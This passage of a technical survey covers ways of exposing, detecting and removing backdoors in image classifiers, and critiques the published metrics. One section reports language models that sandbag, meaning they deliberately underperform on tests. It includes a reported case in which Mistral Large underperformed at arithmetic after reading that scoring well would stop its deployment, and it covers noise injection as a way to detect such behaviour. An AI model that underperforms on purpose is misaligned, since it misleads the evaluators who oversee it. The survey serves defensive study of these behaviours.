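The defender starts with every mask value at 1. In each round, the defender draws a random perturbation, moves it one step in the direction that raises the loss, and then adjusts the mask to lower the combined loss. After 2,000 rounds, the defender prunes every neuron whose mask value is below 0.2, without fine-tuning afterwards.

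In the example above, the backdoor neuron's output on clean images is only 0.1 without a perturbation, so the first term does little to lower its mask value. Under the worst perturbation the output is 0.54, and the second term pushes the mask value down. At m = 0.1 the output becomes (0.1 + 0.4) × 0.6 − 0.3 = 0, so even the worst perturbation cannot activate the neuron on clean images. This mask value is below the threshold, so the defender prunes the neuron.

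With 500 clean images, ANP lowered the average ASR over six attacks on CIFAR-10 from 97.6% to 1.2%, and CA fell by 1.5 points. When other groups later reran ANP, the average ASRs it left were between 14% and 49% (included in the table of RNP results). These later figures are probably a better guide to how ANP does on an unfamiliar model, because Wu and Wang used one set of hyperparameters that suited their attacks, and their BadNets and Blend networks had 5% of the training images poisoned.

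A stronger search does not always find the backdoor more reliably. Wu and Wang varied the limit and the number of perturbation steps in each round on a network with a Blend backdoor:

| Steps per round | ASR at ε = 0.1 (%) | ASR at ε = 0.4 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.19 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 13.40 | 1.30 |
| 5 | 1.06 | 5.30 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 31.34 |

Extra steps help to find the backdoor neurons when the perturbation limit is small, but when it is large, they make so many ordinary neurons look sensitive that the backdoor neurons no longer stand out. AWP probably has the same weakness, because a strong enough perturbation can ruin clean accuracy through almost any neuron.

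### Turning the drift into a detector

*BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses the drift towards the target label to detect backdoors. Xu, Liu and colleagues say that noise on backdoor neurons causes clean images to be classified as the target label, while noise on ordinary neurons spreads the errors evenly over all classes. The claim about ordinary neurons is idealised, since the clean network in Wu and Wang's experiment favoured class 3.

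The drift alone made an unreliable test, because the result varied a good deal from one search to the next. Xu and colleagues suspect the random starting values. They therefore added a mask m on the features that enter the network's final layer, and chose it to minimise

L(features ⊙ m) − L(features ⊙ (1 − m)) + λ|m|

on clean images. The first two terms sort the features into those that support correct answers, which m keeps, and those that lead to wrong ones, which 1 − m keeps. The last term keeps m small. Without it, m can simply grow until it covers every feature and leaves nothing on the other side. The defender then perturbs the network, feeds it clean images, and lets only the features in 1 − m reach the final layer. If the predictions pile up on one label, the defender concludes that the network has a backdoor. For an all-to-all backdoor, the defender has to look at the predictions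 for each true class separately.

Xu and colleagues tested the new detector on 360 CIFAR-10 networks, which covered three architectures and five attacks and included 60 clean networks. It classified 97.2% of the networks correctly, compared with 60.6% for Neural Cleanse, and flagged none of the clean ones. It missed only one Dynamic backdoor, while Neural Cleanse missed them all.

The same perturbation also makes fine-tuning on correct labels more effective. Xu and colleagues added a second loss term that penalizes incorrect labels while the network is perturbed, so that training corrects the backdoor behavior the perturbation exposes. Over five attacks, ordinary fine-tuning left an average ASR of 38.8%, while adding the extra term left 2.2%, with CA one point lower. The gain came entirely from BadNets and Blend, since ordinary fine-tuning had already brought the ASR of the other three attacks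 below 5%.

### Random noise in language models

In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) added random noise to language models to look for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. They reasoned that noise should almost never make an honest model much better, but that it might improve a sandbagging model if it disrupts whatever holds performance down before it damages the underlying ability.

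Their test adds an independent random number to each weight, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The defender raises σ from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001 and measures the model's accuracy at each level. Beyond 0.01 the models became incoherent. The defender repeats the sweep with five random seeds and computes the improvement ratio

φ = m / b

where b is the accuracy without noise and m is the best accuracy at any noise level in any of the five sweeps. A model that scores 20% without noise and 60% at its best has a ratio of 3.

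Developers had fine-tuned some of the models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. For these password-locked models, Tice and colleagues perturbed only the linear layers, using small add-on matrices to make the test faster. Other models were simply instructed to answer wrongly. Mistral Large had no such instruction, but it came across a developer's written warning that the company would not deploy it if it did too well at arithmetic.

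| Model and test | Reason for underperformance | φ when underperforming | φ otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, hazardous-knowledge quiz (WMDP) | Password lock | 3.12 | 1.01 |
| DeepSeek-7B, school mathematics (GSM8k) | Password lock | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Phi-3-medium, school science (AI2) | Instruction | 10.29 | 1.03 |
| Llama-3-8B, hazardous-knowledge quiz (WMDP) | Instruction | 1.18 | 1.07 |
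| Mistral Large, school mathematics (GSM8k) | Developer's note | 1.52 | 1.08 |

For the password-locked models, "otherwise" means the same model with the password in the prompt. Mistral Large's score rose from 66.6% to 100% on 30 problems at the best noise settings, and its written reasoning no longer mentioned the consequences of scoring well.

Tice and colleagues also trained a small decision-tree classifier to recognise sandbagging from the ratio alone. They tested it on each model after training it on the others, and its accuracy averaged 96.2%, compared with 86.7% for a linear classifier. Most of the examples came from models instructed to answer wrongly, so the result is weaker evidence of how well the classifier detects models trained to hide an ability.

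Noise can produce a high ratio without recovering much ability. On a quiz with four options, a model that picks wrong answers on purpose might score 5%. Noise that reduced it to guessing would raise its score to 25%, for a ratio of 5. Guessing cannot explain the DeepSeek result, because the mathematics problems are not multiple-choice, but the DeepSeek ratio has a standard error of 1.67, so its size is quite uncertain. Taking the best of about 500 noisy measurements also raises the ratio a little for every model, which may be why some honest models reached 1.05 or even 1.14.

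### Why hidden ability is a different problem

A password-locked model and a backdoored model both change their behaviour when a secret string appears, but they do so in opposite directions.

| Model | Without the secret string | With the secret string | What noise would have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password-locked | Performs badly | Performs well | Break the mechanism that suppresses ability |
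| Backdoored | Performs well | Misbehaves | Make the misbehaviour appear, or remove normal behaviour and leave the backdoor working |

In a password-locked model, the suppression is active on every ordinary question, so noise that happens to break it raises the score. In a backdoored model, the harmful mechanism is dormant on ordinary questions, so noise lowers the score as it would in a clean model, whether or not it breaks the mechanism. The defender also doesn't know what the misbehaviour is, and so has no metric for it comparable to test accuracy.

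Random noise is also a poor way to switch on a particular mechanism. In a model with n weights, noise of standard deviation σ has a total length of about σ√n, but it typically moves the weights only about σ in any one direction. In a model with 7 billion weights, an adversarial perturbation of the same length could therefore go about √n ≈ 84,000 times as far in the direction that activates a backdoor. The comparison is crude because many directions may activate the backdoor, but it shows why a result for AWP does not carry over to random noise. Noise injection worked on password-locked models, but that does not establish that it would expose a trojan, because Tice and colleagues did not test it on one.

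### Later tests of noise injection

A later test on password-locked models gave much weaker results. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) injected noise into two models based on Llama-3.3-70B that one team had trained to underperform without being caught. The average improvement ratio was 1.094 on tasks where the models underperformed and 1.038 on tasks where they did not. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.018) but inconsistent between tasks, and the models often improved even when the prompt contained the password.

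Taylor and colleagues judged that the method was unreliable and could not be used to distinguish sandbagging from ordinary underperformance. They ran this test after the main exercise, when they already knew which models were sandbagging, so a real auditor would have had a harder job. In the same study, fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration of a task restored full performance on that task, though it sometimes improved the honest models too.

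Noise injection also needs access to the weights, as *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) notes in its survey of detection methods. An outside evaluator who can only prompt a model cannot use noise injection.

### Scaling the parameters

Multiplying parameters by a constant requires no search or random draws. *IBD-PSC* (Hou, Feng and colleagues, 2024) uses this method to test inputs for triggers while an image classifier is in service. It enlarges some of the classifier's parameters and checks whether the prediction for an input holds. A prediction that depends on a trigger should hold, while one that depends on ordinary image content should weaken.

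An earlier detector, SCALE-UP, scales up the pixel values of the input instead. Pixel values, unlike parameters, have an upper limit of 255, so a white trigger can vanish when the area around it also turns white, and a clean image made up of black and white pixels hardly changes.

The defender needs the weights and, in the main tests, 100 clean images. The preparation takes place once:

1. Multiply the scale and shift of the last BatchNorm layer by 1.5, then do the same for the last two layers, the last three, and so on.
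2. Stop at the first number of layers, k, at which the network misclassifies more than 60% of the clean images.
3. Keep five amplified copies, with the last k, k + 1, k + 2, k + 3 and k + 4 layers enlarged.

For each incoming image, the defender records the original network's prediction y′ and computes the average probability that the five copies give to y′. If this average, which Hou and colleagues call the PSC value, exceeds 0.9, the defender rejects the image. Suppose the original network classifies a clean image as a cat, and the copies give "cat" probabilities of 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. The average is 0.3, so the image passes. If the original network assigns a triggered image to the target label, and the copies give that label probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96, the average is 0.976, so the defender rejects the image.

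The amplified copies are in effect partly exposed models. At the stopping point, their accuracy on clean images is just under 40%. IBD-PSC uses their confidence much as BaDExpert uses its backdoor expert's confidence, but producing the copies requires no training.

On CIFAR-10, IBD-PSC averaged an AUROC of 99.2%, compared with 66.3% for STRIP. It averaged 96.9% on traffic signs and 99.0% on a 200-class subset of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. In most of these tests, the attacker had poisoned far more of the training data than in the BaDExpert experiments. Hou and colleagues also tested three attacks at lower poisoning rates, down to 2%, and AUROC stayed above 98%.

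They also offer a theoretical explanation. They prove that if a layer's features follow a mixture of normal distributions, enlarging the BatchNorm parameters can make the features arbitrarily large, and that the network always predicts the target class once the features exceed a certain size. Wu and Wang found the same drift toward the target class under adversarial perturbation. The network already assigns triggered images the target label, so its predictions for them do not change.

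The theorem implies that predictions for clean images in the target class would also hold, so the detector would wrongly reject them. For most attacks this did not happen, because at a factor of 1.5 the copies' confidence in these images also fell. Hou and colleagues report that, contrary to their expectations, the copies tended to move these images into classes that are hard to learn. The drift in the theorem therefore does not fully describe the effect of moderate scaling.

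For some attacks, though, the problem was real:

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Clean target-class images rejected (%) | Other clean images rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.20 | 1.88 |
| Blend | 18.34 | 2.64 |
| ISSBA | 17.22 | 0.61 |
| WaNet | 69.20 | 8.16 |

Based on the WaNet figures, the detector would reject about 14% of all clean images if the ten classes were equally common, even though its AUROC for that attack was 98.4%. A defender could raise the threshold above 0.9 to reject fewer clean images, but this might let more triggered images through.

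## Measuring exposure and telling it apart from damage

Any of the four exposure techniques will ruin a network's normal performance if applied strongly enough, whether or not the network has a backdoor. A useful measure of exposure therefore has to distinguish a surviving backdoor from damage alone. The score Li and colleagues used to compare the four techniques only partly does this.

### The Backdoor Exposure Metric

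The Backdoor Exposure Metric (BEM) uses the attack success rate (ASR) and clean accuracy (CA) after each of the first t epochs of exposure:

BEM = mean(ASR − CA) / mean(ASR)

The score equals 1 − mean(CA)/mean(ASR), so it depends only on the ratio of the two averages. An untouched BadNets model with an ASR of 100% and a CA of 90.9% scores (100 − 90.9)/100, or 0.09. The untouched Dynamic model scores 0.00 because its ASR is slightly lower than its CA. If exposure lowers CA to 20% and leaves ASR at 95%, the score is 75/95, or 0.79.

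Li and colleagues report these scores on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | Pruning | Confusion fine-tuning | Weight perturbation (AWP) | Clean unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OnePixel (a single altered pixel) | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| BadNets | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Trojan (patch) | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Blend | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| SIG | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Clean-label (Turner and colleagues) | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.87 |
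| Smooth (low-frequency pattern) | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Nash (photo filter) | 0.62 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Dynamic | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| WaNet | 0.64 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.92 |

Clean unlearning has the best average, but AWP beats it on OnePixel, BadNets, Nash and WaNet. AWP falls behind mainly on Blend and the clean-label attack. Without the clean-label attack, the averages would be 0.91 for AWP and 0.93 for clean unlearning. The paper doesn't report variation between runs, so a difference as small as 1.00 versus 0.99 on Nash means little.

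The ranking also depends on when each technique stops. A pruned model that meets the recipe's targets (a CA of about 30% and an ASR of at least 90%) scores between 0.67 and 0.70, however cleanly the pruning has isolated the backdoor. Clean unlearning continues until CA falls below 10%, at which point a model with an intact backdoor scores at least 0.90. Min and colleagues stop their version of unlearning when accuracy on the defence data falls below 20%, which would give a score of about 0.80 if test accuracy were the same. A fairer comparison would bring all four techniques to the same CA and compare the remaining ASR.

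Averaging over epochs is also a problem because AWP runs for a single epoch, pruning has no epochs, and Li and colleagues do not give a value for t.

### What a high score can hide

Li and colleagues describe the score as relative to the original ASR, but their formula divides by the ASR of the exposed model. A technique that destroys most of the backdoor can therefore get a high score. A model with an ASR of 20% and a CA of 1% scores 0.95, while a model with an ASR of 100% and a CA of 10% scores 0.90. Dividing by an original ASR of 100% would lower the first score to 0.19 and leave the second at 0.90, which would rank the models correctly.

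That repair does not help with a model that assigns every input the same label. Adding a very large constant to a clean ten-class network's score for class 0 makes it classify every image as class 0. If class 0 is the target label, the network's ASR is 100%, its CA is 10% and its BEM is 0.90. That BEM is higher than clean unlearning's on four of the ten attacks, even though the network never had a backdoor and the trigger has no effect on it.

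No formula based only on ASR and CA can detect this, because a successfully exposed model could have the same two values. A constant model's score also depends on the number of classes. With K equally common classes, the score is 1 − 1/K, which is 0.50 for a two-class sentiment task and 0.95 for twenty classes, so scores from different datasets are not comparable.

The highest-scoring models in the table do not have label consistency in the strict sense. On a balanced ten-class test set, a model with complete label consistency has a CA of 10% and cannot score above 0.90. A score of 0.99 means a CA of about 1%, so the model must misclassify at least nine in ten target-class images.

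The score also conflicts with other evidence in the same paper. Li and colleagues judged from a plot of the networks' internal features that AWP had trouble isolating the Nash backdoor, but AWP scored 1.00 on Nash. AWP got its worst score, 0.61, on the clean-label attack, but it also got its best result on that attack when they ran STRIP on the exposed models.

An experiment from 2023 suggests that predictions on clean images are not enough to judge an exposed model, because gradient ascent also changes the network in ways those predictions do not show. Li and colleagues unlearned a network by gradient ascent, then trained another copy of the original using the unlearned network's predictions on the defence data as labels. The two copies should have behaved much alike on these images, but recovery and pruning worked much worse from the trained copy. For the Dynamic attack, the final ASR was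 76.06% from the trained copy and 15.24% from the unlearned one. For BadNets, the final CA was 80.58% from the trained copy and 92.22% from the unlearned one.

### The same drift in a clean model

The two-feature model used to explain clean unlearning shows how a network without a backdoor can look exposed. A clean version has the same weight on image content as the backdoored version but a weight of 0 on the trigger, and gradient ascent raises the content weight from −2 to 2 in both.

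| Model | Target probability before: clean image | Before: triggered image | After: clean image | After: triggered image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 0.12 | 0.998 | 0.88 | 0.99995 |
| Clean | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

After ascent, both models assign every image to the target class. The clean model's ASR rises from 0% to 100%, although its response to the trigger is still zero. A defender who has only clean images sees the same change in both models, from 0.12 to 0.88, and cannot tell them apart.

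With only one wrong class, the drift has nowhere else to go. In a ten-class network it could in principle scatter, but gradient ascent tends to magnify any lean towards one class. The last layer usually adds a constant, or bias, b_k to the score of each class k. The derivative of the average loss with respect to it is

∂L/∂b_k = p̄_k − q_k

where p̄_k is the average probability that the network gives to class k and q_k is the share of images with that label. Suppose a tenth of the images are frogs and the network gives "frog" an average probability of 0.12. Ordinary training lowers the frog bias and corrects the excess. Ascent raises the bias, so the network predicts "frog" more often, the derivative grows, and the next step is larger. This feedback needs no trigger.

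The rest of the network changes too, and ascent on real frog pictures pushes those pictures away from "frog", so the collapse may be incomplete. Wu and Wang's tests of weight perturbation suggest that clean and backdoored networks differ in how much they drift, so a defender needs to know from experiments how much drift a clean network would show.

### Two further measurements

The first is the target rate, the share of untriggered images from other classes that the exposed model assigns to the target label. Subtracting it from ASR shows how much the trigger itself changes the predictions. In these examples, only the ASR and CA in the first row come from a real model:

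| Ten-class model | ASR (%) | CA (%) | Target rate (%) | BEM | ASR minus target rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched BadNets model | 100 | 90.9 | About 1 | 0.09 | About 99 |
| Clean predictions random, trigger works | 100 | 10 | 10 | 0.90 | 90 |
| Constant output | 100 | 10 | 100 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Backdoor mostly destroyed | 20 | 1 | 11 | 0.95 | 9 |

The difference separates the second row from the third, which BEM cannot do. But the difference is also zero for a backdoored model that has come to predict the target label for every input, even if it still responds to the trigger. A researcher who knows the trigger can look at the target-class score instead of the label. In the two-feature model, the trigger raises that score by 8 in the backdoored version and by 0 in the clean one, both before and after ascent.

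A defender who does not know the trigger cannot measure ASR and so needs the second measurement, the result of the same procedure on clean models. Neither exposure paper reports one. In 2023, Li and colleagues achieved perfect label detection, but only on models they had backdoored themselves. In 2024, Li and colleagues went further and wrote that "a backdoor label indicates the existence of a backdoor trigger", but they gave no false-alarm rate for this rule. An unlearned network always has some most-predicted class, so the rule would flag every clean network too, unless the defender also required a minimum concentration of predictions in that class.

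Both papers also used class 0 as the target label for every attack. If CIFAR-10 networks tended to collapse towards class 0 (aeroplanes) even without a backdoor, the test would find the right label without detecting the attack. Wu and Wang's clean network leaned towards class 3, which is mildly reassuring, but they used a different technique. Repeating the test with other target classes would be an easy way to settle this.

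The evidence is better for weight perturbation, because Xu, Liu and colleagues tested their detector on 60 clean networks. It flagged none of them, though its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 5%. Of the rival detectors in the same test, Unicorn flagged 20 networks, FeatureRE flagged 10, and Neural Cleanse flagged none.

Even a 5% false-alarm rate can be too high when backdoors are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 downloaded models have a backdoor, and a detector flags all 10 along with 5% of the 990 clean models. That makes about 60 alarms, of which about 50 are false.

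Studies of backdoor defences often lack controls. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on these defences and ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own. One of the main gaps they identify is insufficient reporting of how defences behave when there is no attack.

### Weighing a defence on a never-poisoned twin

Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, turned this control into a measuring procedure for removal methods. A paper on removal normally reports how much clean accuracy the backdoored model lost. That figure mixes the cost of removing the backdoor with whatever the method does to any network. To separate them, the evaluator trains a twin with the same recipe, schedule and random seed but without the poison, and runs the identical defence on it:

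tare = CA of the twin before the defence − CA of the twin after it

The name comes from weighing goods, where the tare is the weight of the container.

BackdoorBench, the benchmark they used, does not accept a poisoning rate of zero, so most of their twins contain up to ten poisoned images out of 50,000. They accept a twin as a control only if its ASR is below 5%. Ten images with a Blend trigger gave the twin an ASR of 11% to 16%, so they had to reduce the number to one.

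Eight defences were run against BadNets with 11 random seeds. Three of them rely on unlearning. SAU and I-BAU use adversarially altered images, and anti-backdoor learning (ABL) targets suspicious training samples.

| Defence | Accuracy lost by the backdoored model (points) | Accuracy lost by the twin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.01 | 0.13 |
| Neural Attention Distillation | 2.10 | 0.33 |
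| Fine-pruning | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Neural Cleanse with repair | 1.53 | 1.31 |
| Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) | 6.50 | 2.49 |
| SAU | 1.39 | 2.70 |
| I-BAU | 3.85 | 5.70 |
| ABL | 9.4 | 33.2 |

Excluding ABL, the backdoored models lost 2.34 points on average and the twins lost 1.98, a difference of 0.36 points. But the twins started 2.06 points higher, so the gap between the two groups after the defence was 2.42 points. Xu, Xu and Zhu show that the share of either figure due to removal cannot be determined from the data, so they report the tare next to the usual loss without subtracting it.

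A model's starting point can even determine whether a defence appears to raise or lower its accuracy. BackdoorBench trains its WaNet models with a learning rate that never falls, which leaves them less accurate than they could be. Fine-tuning then appears to improve them, and it also improves the never-poisoned twin by 1.99 points. When Xu, Xu and Zhu changed only the learning-rate schedule, the average effect of three defences on the WaNet twins went from a gain of 1.84 points to a loss of 0.78. Giving the BadNets twins the faulty schedule turned a loss of 0.50 into a gain of 2.08. The apparent difference between the attacks therefore came from their training settings. Exposure scores could differ between attacks for the same reason, since Li and colleagues adjusted the training settings of several attacks to make them work well.

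Neural Cleanse raised false alarms on 5 of the 11 BadNets twins and on 16 of 50 twins over seven attacks, compared with zero out of 60 in the tests by Xu, Liu and colleagues. The networks and implementations differed, so a false-alarm rate from one set-up is a poor guide to another.

Damage can also look like successful removal. A network that has collapsed to predicting a single class other than the target has an ASR of 0%. Xu, Xu and Zhu therefore count a removal as successful only if CA stays within 20 points of its starting value. This rule excluded 48 runs of reconstructive neuron pruning, the method built on clean unlearning, in which ASR was low only because the defence had destroyed the model.

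Exposure is meant to reduce clean accuracy, so the tare itself is not very informative. A researcher can still use the twin by exposing both models in the same way, applying the trigger to both, and comparing their ASRs and target rates. If the twin's ASR also rises to 100%, the backdoored model's high ASR is not evidence that its backdoor survived.

### When no twin exists

Building a twin requires knowing which training samples were poisoned, and someone who has downloaded a model does not know this. Xu, Xu and Zhu suggest substituting an independently trained clean model with the same architecture and recipe. For fine-tuning, fine-pruning, distillation and SAU, the substitute's accuracy after the defence differed from the twin's by only 0.12 to 0.68 points on average. For Neural Cleanse, I-BAU, ANP and ABL, the difference was 1.58 to 6.79 points, because their results vary so much from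 run to run. Xu, Xu and Zhu advise running the defence on two or three clean models first to measure this variation.

Two or three clean reference models are too few to set a false-alarm rate for exposure. Suppose a defender exposes n such models and flags the suspect if its predictions are more concentrated on one label than those of every reference. If the suspect is clean and was trained with the same recipe as the references, the chance of a false alarm is 1/(n + 1), which is 25% with three references and 5% with 19. A defender with 500 images cannot train these models from scratch, so the test is practical only when the training recipe and a trustworthy dataset are public.

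For a fine-tuned model, the public model it started from may serve as a reference. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) gives an example with CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The researchers reconstructed a candidate trigger from a copy of CLIP with a SIG backdoor, and the copy consistently classified images carrying this trigger as "television". But the clean CLIP model did the same, so the trigger was exploiting a bias that predated the attack. The class score that differed most between the two models was the one for "banana", the attacker's real target.

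This comparison fails if the reference has the same backdoor, as it would if the attacker had tampered with the public model before anyone fine-tuned it.

Without a reference, the defender can repeat the exposure with different clean images, random starts and techniques. A planted target label should recur, although a label the network is naturally biased towards, such as class 3, might too. If a label recurs, the defender can try to reconstruct a trigger for it from the exposed copy and test that trigger on the original model. If the trigger works there, damage from the exposure cannot explain the result, but the trigger could still be a natural shortcut, like the patch that made CLIP predict "television".

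## What exposed models add to detection and removal

Li and colleagues tested whether exposing a backdoor helps detection and removal. They ran Neural Cleanse, STRIP and four removal methods on exposed copies of ten backdoored CIFAR-10 networks, with 500 clean images for each. On average, exposure improved STRIP and all four removal methods. But the best exposure technique depended on the method used next, and exposure made results worse for some attacks.

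### Neural Cleanse with a single suspect

Neural Cleanse normally searches for a trigger for every label, then flags any label whose trigger is suspiciously small. An exposed model tends to give clean images the target label, so the defender can treat its most-predicted class as the suspected target and search the exposed model for that label's trigger alone. The time saved grows with the number of classes. Wang and colleagues reported that scanning 1,283 face labels took 5.2 hours, or about 15 seconds per label.

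With clean unlearning as the exposure step, this approach found the backdoor every time:

| Attack | Detection rate, original model (%) | Detection rate after clean unlearning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 90 | 100 |
| Trojan, Blend | 80 each | 100 |
| Clean-label (Turner and colleagues) | 70 | 100 |
| OnePixel | 60 | 100 |
| SIG, Dynamic, WaNet | 40 each | 100 |
| Smooth, Nash | 10 each | 100 |
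| Average of all 10 | 52 | 100 |

The paper gives the average for the original models as 68%, but its ten figures average 52%. It calls these figures AUROCs, but they are all multiples of ten, so they look more like counts of successes in ten attempts. An AUROC would also require clean models, and Li and colleagues mention none in this test. The 100% probably means that the method found the right label in models that all had backdoors, so it gives no information about false alarms.

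If Neural Cleanse searches for a trigger only for the exposed label, its anomaly index can't be used to decide whether the model is backdoored, because the index compares the trigger for one label with the triggers for the others. The decision then depends on the exposed label alone, and Neural Cleanse contributes only the reconstructed trigger.

Too much exposure could prevent Neural Cleanse from recovering the trigger. Suppose the exposed model already assigns 99.5% of clean images to "dog". Neural Cleanse keeps raising its penalty on large triggers as long as more than 99% of the images are classified as dogs. An empty mask already meets that threshold, so the search can shrink the trigger to nothing. The defender could stop the exposure earlier, or take only the label from the exposed model and search for its trigger on the original. The exposed models of Li and colleagues must have still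 assigned some images to other classes, because the triggers they show for BadNets, Blend, Trojan and the clean-label attack have sensible shapes and less noise than those from the original models.

The other exposure techniques helped less. Pruning and confusion fine-tuning (CFT) worked well with Neural Cleanse on BadNets, Trojan and Blend, but their detection rates on SIG, Nash, Dynamic and WaNet were only 40% to 70%. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) scored about 30 points lower than clean unlearning on Smooth. Li and colleagues suspect that AWP cannot separate the backdoor from the normal task when the trigger closely resembles ordinary image content.

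### STRIP after the normal task is gone

STRIP blends an incoming image with clean ones and flags it if the average entropy of the predictions is low. The defender can run the same test on the exposed model without changing anything else. Whether this helps depends on how the exposed model fails on clean images, as some invented predictions from a ten-class model show:

| Model | Prediction for a clean blend | Prediction for a triggered blend | Entropy, clean | Entropy, triggered |
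|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for three classes | 0.95 for the target, 0.05 for another class | 1.30 | 0.29 |
| Exposed, unsure about clean images | 0.1 for every class | 0.95 for the target, 0.05 for another class | 3.32 | 0.29 |
| Exposed, target label for everything | 0.99 for the target, 0.01 for another class | 0.999 for the target, 0.001 for another class | 0.08 | 0.01 |

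Uncertainty on clean images widens the gap, while a complete drift to the target label nearly closes it. AUROC could stay high even then, because it depends only on the order of the scores. But the defender would have to set a threshold between two values close to zero, where small variations between images could cause many errors.

Li and colleagues report these AUROCs:

| Attack | STRIP alone (%) | After pruning (%) | After CFT (%) | After AWP (%) | After clean unlearning (%) |
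|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OnePixel | 48.31 | 63.12 | 81.12 | 91.07 | 91.57 |
| BadNets | 66.47 | 87.06 | 99.17 | 95.67 | 98.16 |
| Trojan | 47.04 | 80.13 | 98.81 | 89.99 | 95.12 |
| Blend | 33.72 | 69.14 | 79.94 | 89.99 | 89.98 |
| SIG | 28.65 | 50.34 | 89.87 | 79.88 | 81.29 |
| Clean-label | 97.82 | 68.84 | 91.21 | 99.99 | 92.93 |
| Smooth | 47.42 | 64.23 | 94.54 | 98.88 | 94.13 |
| Nash | 40.94 | 61.46 | 76.14 | 81.80 | 85.59 |
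| Dynamic | 74.69 | 86.95 | 87.96 | 89.99 | 97.24 |
| WaNet | 54.02 | 73.66 | 80.42 | 78.62 | 83.36 |
| Average | 53.91 | 70.49 | 87.92 | 89.59 | 90.94 |

Clean unlearning has the best average but is best on only four attacks. CFT scored much lower than AWP on the Backdoor Exposure Metric (0.76 against 0.88) but comes close to it here. One possible reason is that training on random wrong labels makes a network's predictions on clean images uncertain, which STRIP requires.

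Exposure mostly made STRIP worse at detecting the clean-label attack, which the paper calls Adv. STRIP alone scored 97.82%. Pruning reduced this to 68.84%, CFT and clean unlearning reduced it by smaller amounts, and only AWP raised it. Li and colleagues suggest that a pruned network gives steadier predictions on blends of clean images, so the entropy of those predictions falls and clean images start to look like triggered inputs. A defender who does not know the attack cannot tell whether exposure will help or hurt detection, which is a reason to run STRIP on both the original and the exposed model.

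Li and colleagues contradict themselves about how to read the entropy. When they present the method, they write that higher entropy means an input is more likely to contain a trigger, but when they discuss the results, they write that triggered inputs have low entropy and that exposure widens the gap. They almost certainly meant the second, which agrees with the original STRIP and with their explanation for pruning.

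The direction matters because reversing it turns an AUROC of 28.65% into 71.35%. STRIP alone scored below 50% on six of the ten attacks, so reversing the direction would have improved its results on those six. Even with the better direction for each attack, STRIP alone would average only 64.7%, less than any of the four exposure techniques achieved.

Some of the figures are also doubtful. The text gives 99.99% for clean unlearning on Trojan, but the table gives 95.12%, and AWP has exactly 89.99% on three different attacks. The baseline, STRIP alone, is also weak. It reached only 66% on BadNets, the kind of patch attack it was designed for, and Xie and colleagues measured an average of 70.2% for STRIP over their own 12 attacks. The true benefit of exposure may therefore be smaller than 37 points.

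Measuring entropy may not be the best way to use an exposed model. BaDExpert uses the exposed copy's confidence instead and averaged 99.0%, though with four times as much clean data and against different attacks.

### Removal from an exposed model

For removal, Li and colleagues combined each exposure technique with four methods: fine-tuning on correct labels, adversarial neuron pruning (ANP), anti-backdoor learning (ABL) and their own Recover-Pruning. Before any defence, the average attack success rate (ASR) was 98.94% and average clean accuracy (CA) was 91.87%. This grid gives the average ASR afterwards, with CA in brackets:

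| Exposure | Fine-tuning | ANP | ABL | Recover-Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.29 (92.20) | 9.61 (91.92) | 37.57 (86.04) | 7.53 (91.04) |
| Pruning | 31.53 (86.85) | 4.08 (91.21) | 28.58 (86.33) | 3.14 (91.26) |
| CFT | 33.46 (91.58) | 3.60 (91.37) | 3.38 (87.90) | 2.80 (91.32) |
| AWP | 17.16 (87.20) | 3.90 (91.75) | 2.23 (90.07) | 2.46 (90.82) |
| Clean unlearning | 6.88 (89.69) | 2.73 (90.91) | 10.68 (90.81) | 1.37 (91.40) |

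Small differences in the grid mean little, so the choice of exposure technique hardly seems to matter for ANP and Recover-Pruning, though it matters a great deal for fine-tuning and ABL. In a separate comparison in the same paper, ANP left an average ASR of 13.63% without exposure and 9.61% with it. On the clean-label attack, it left 53.32% without exposure and 6.56% with it.

Fine-tuning worked far better after clean unlearning. Training on correct labels barely changes a network that is already accurate. But after unlearning by gradient ascent, the network might give the target label a probability of 0.98 for a picture of a cat, so fine-tuning has a large error to correct. If ascent has strengthened the weights that favour the target label, as Lin and colleagues found, the correction should weaken them. Li and colleagues say the mechanism needs more study.

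CFT also leaves a large error to correct, but mostly because the network has learned to classify the cat as a deer or a truck. Fine-tuning can correct this without making the target label less likely, which may be why fine-tuning after CFT still left an average ASR of 33.46%. On BadNets, Trojan and Nash, it did worse than fine-tuning without any exposure.

ABL depends on a good copy of the trigger. It was designed for defenders who have the poisoned training set, which these defenders lack. The paper's appendix suggests that Li and colleagues recovered a trigger with Neural Cleanse, then used ABL's unlearning step to erase the network's response to it. Without exposure, this left ASRs above 99% for OnePixel, Smooth and the clean-label attack, and an average of about 11% for the other seven attacks.

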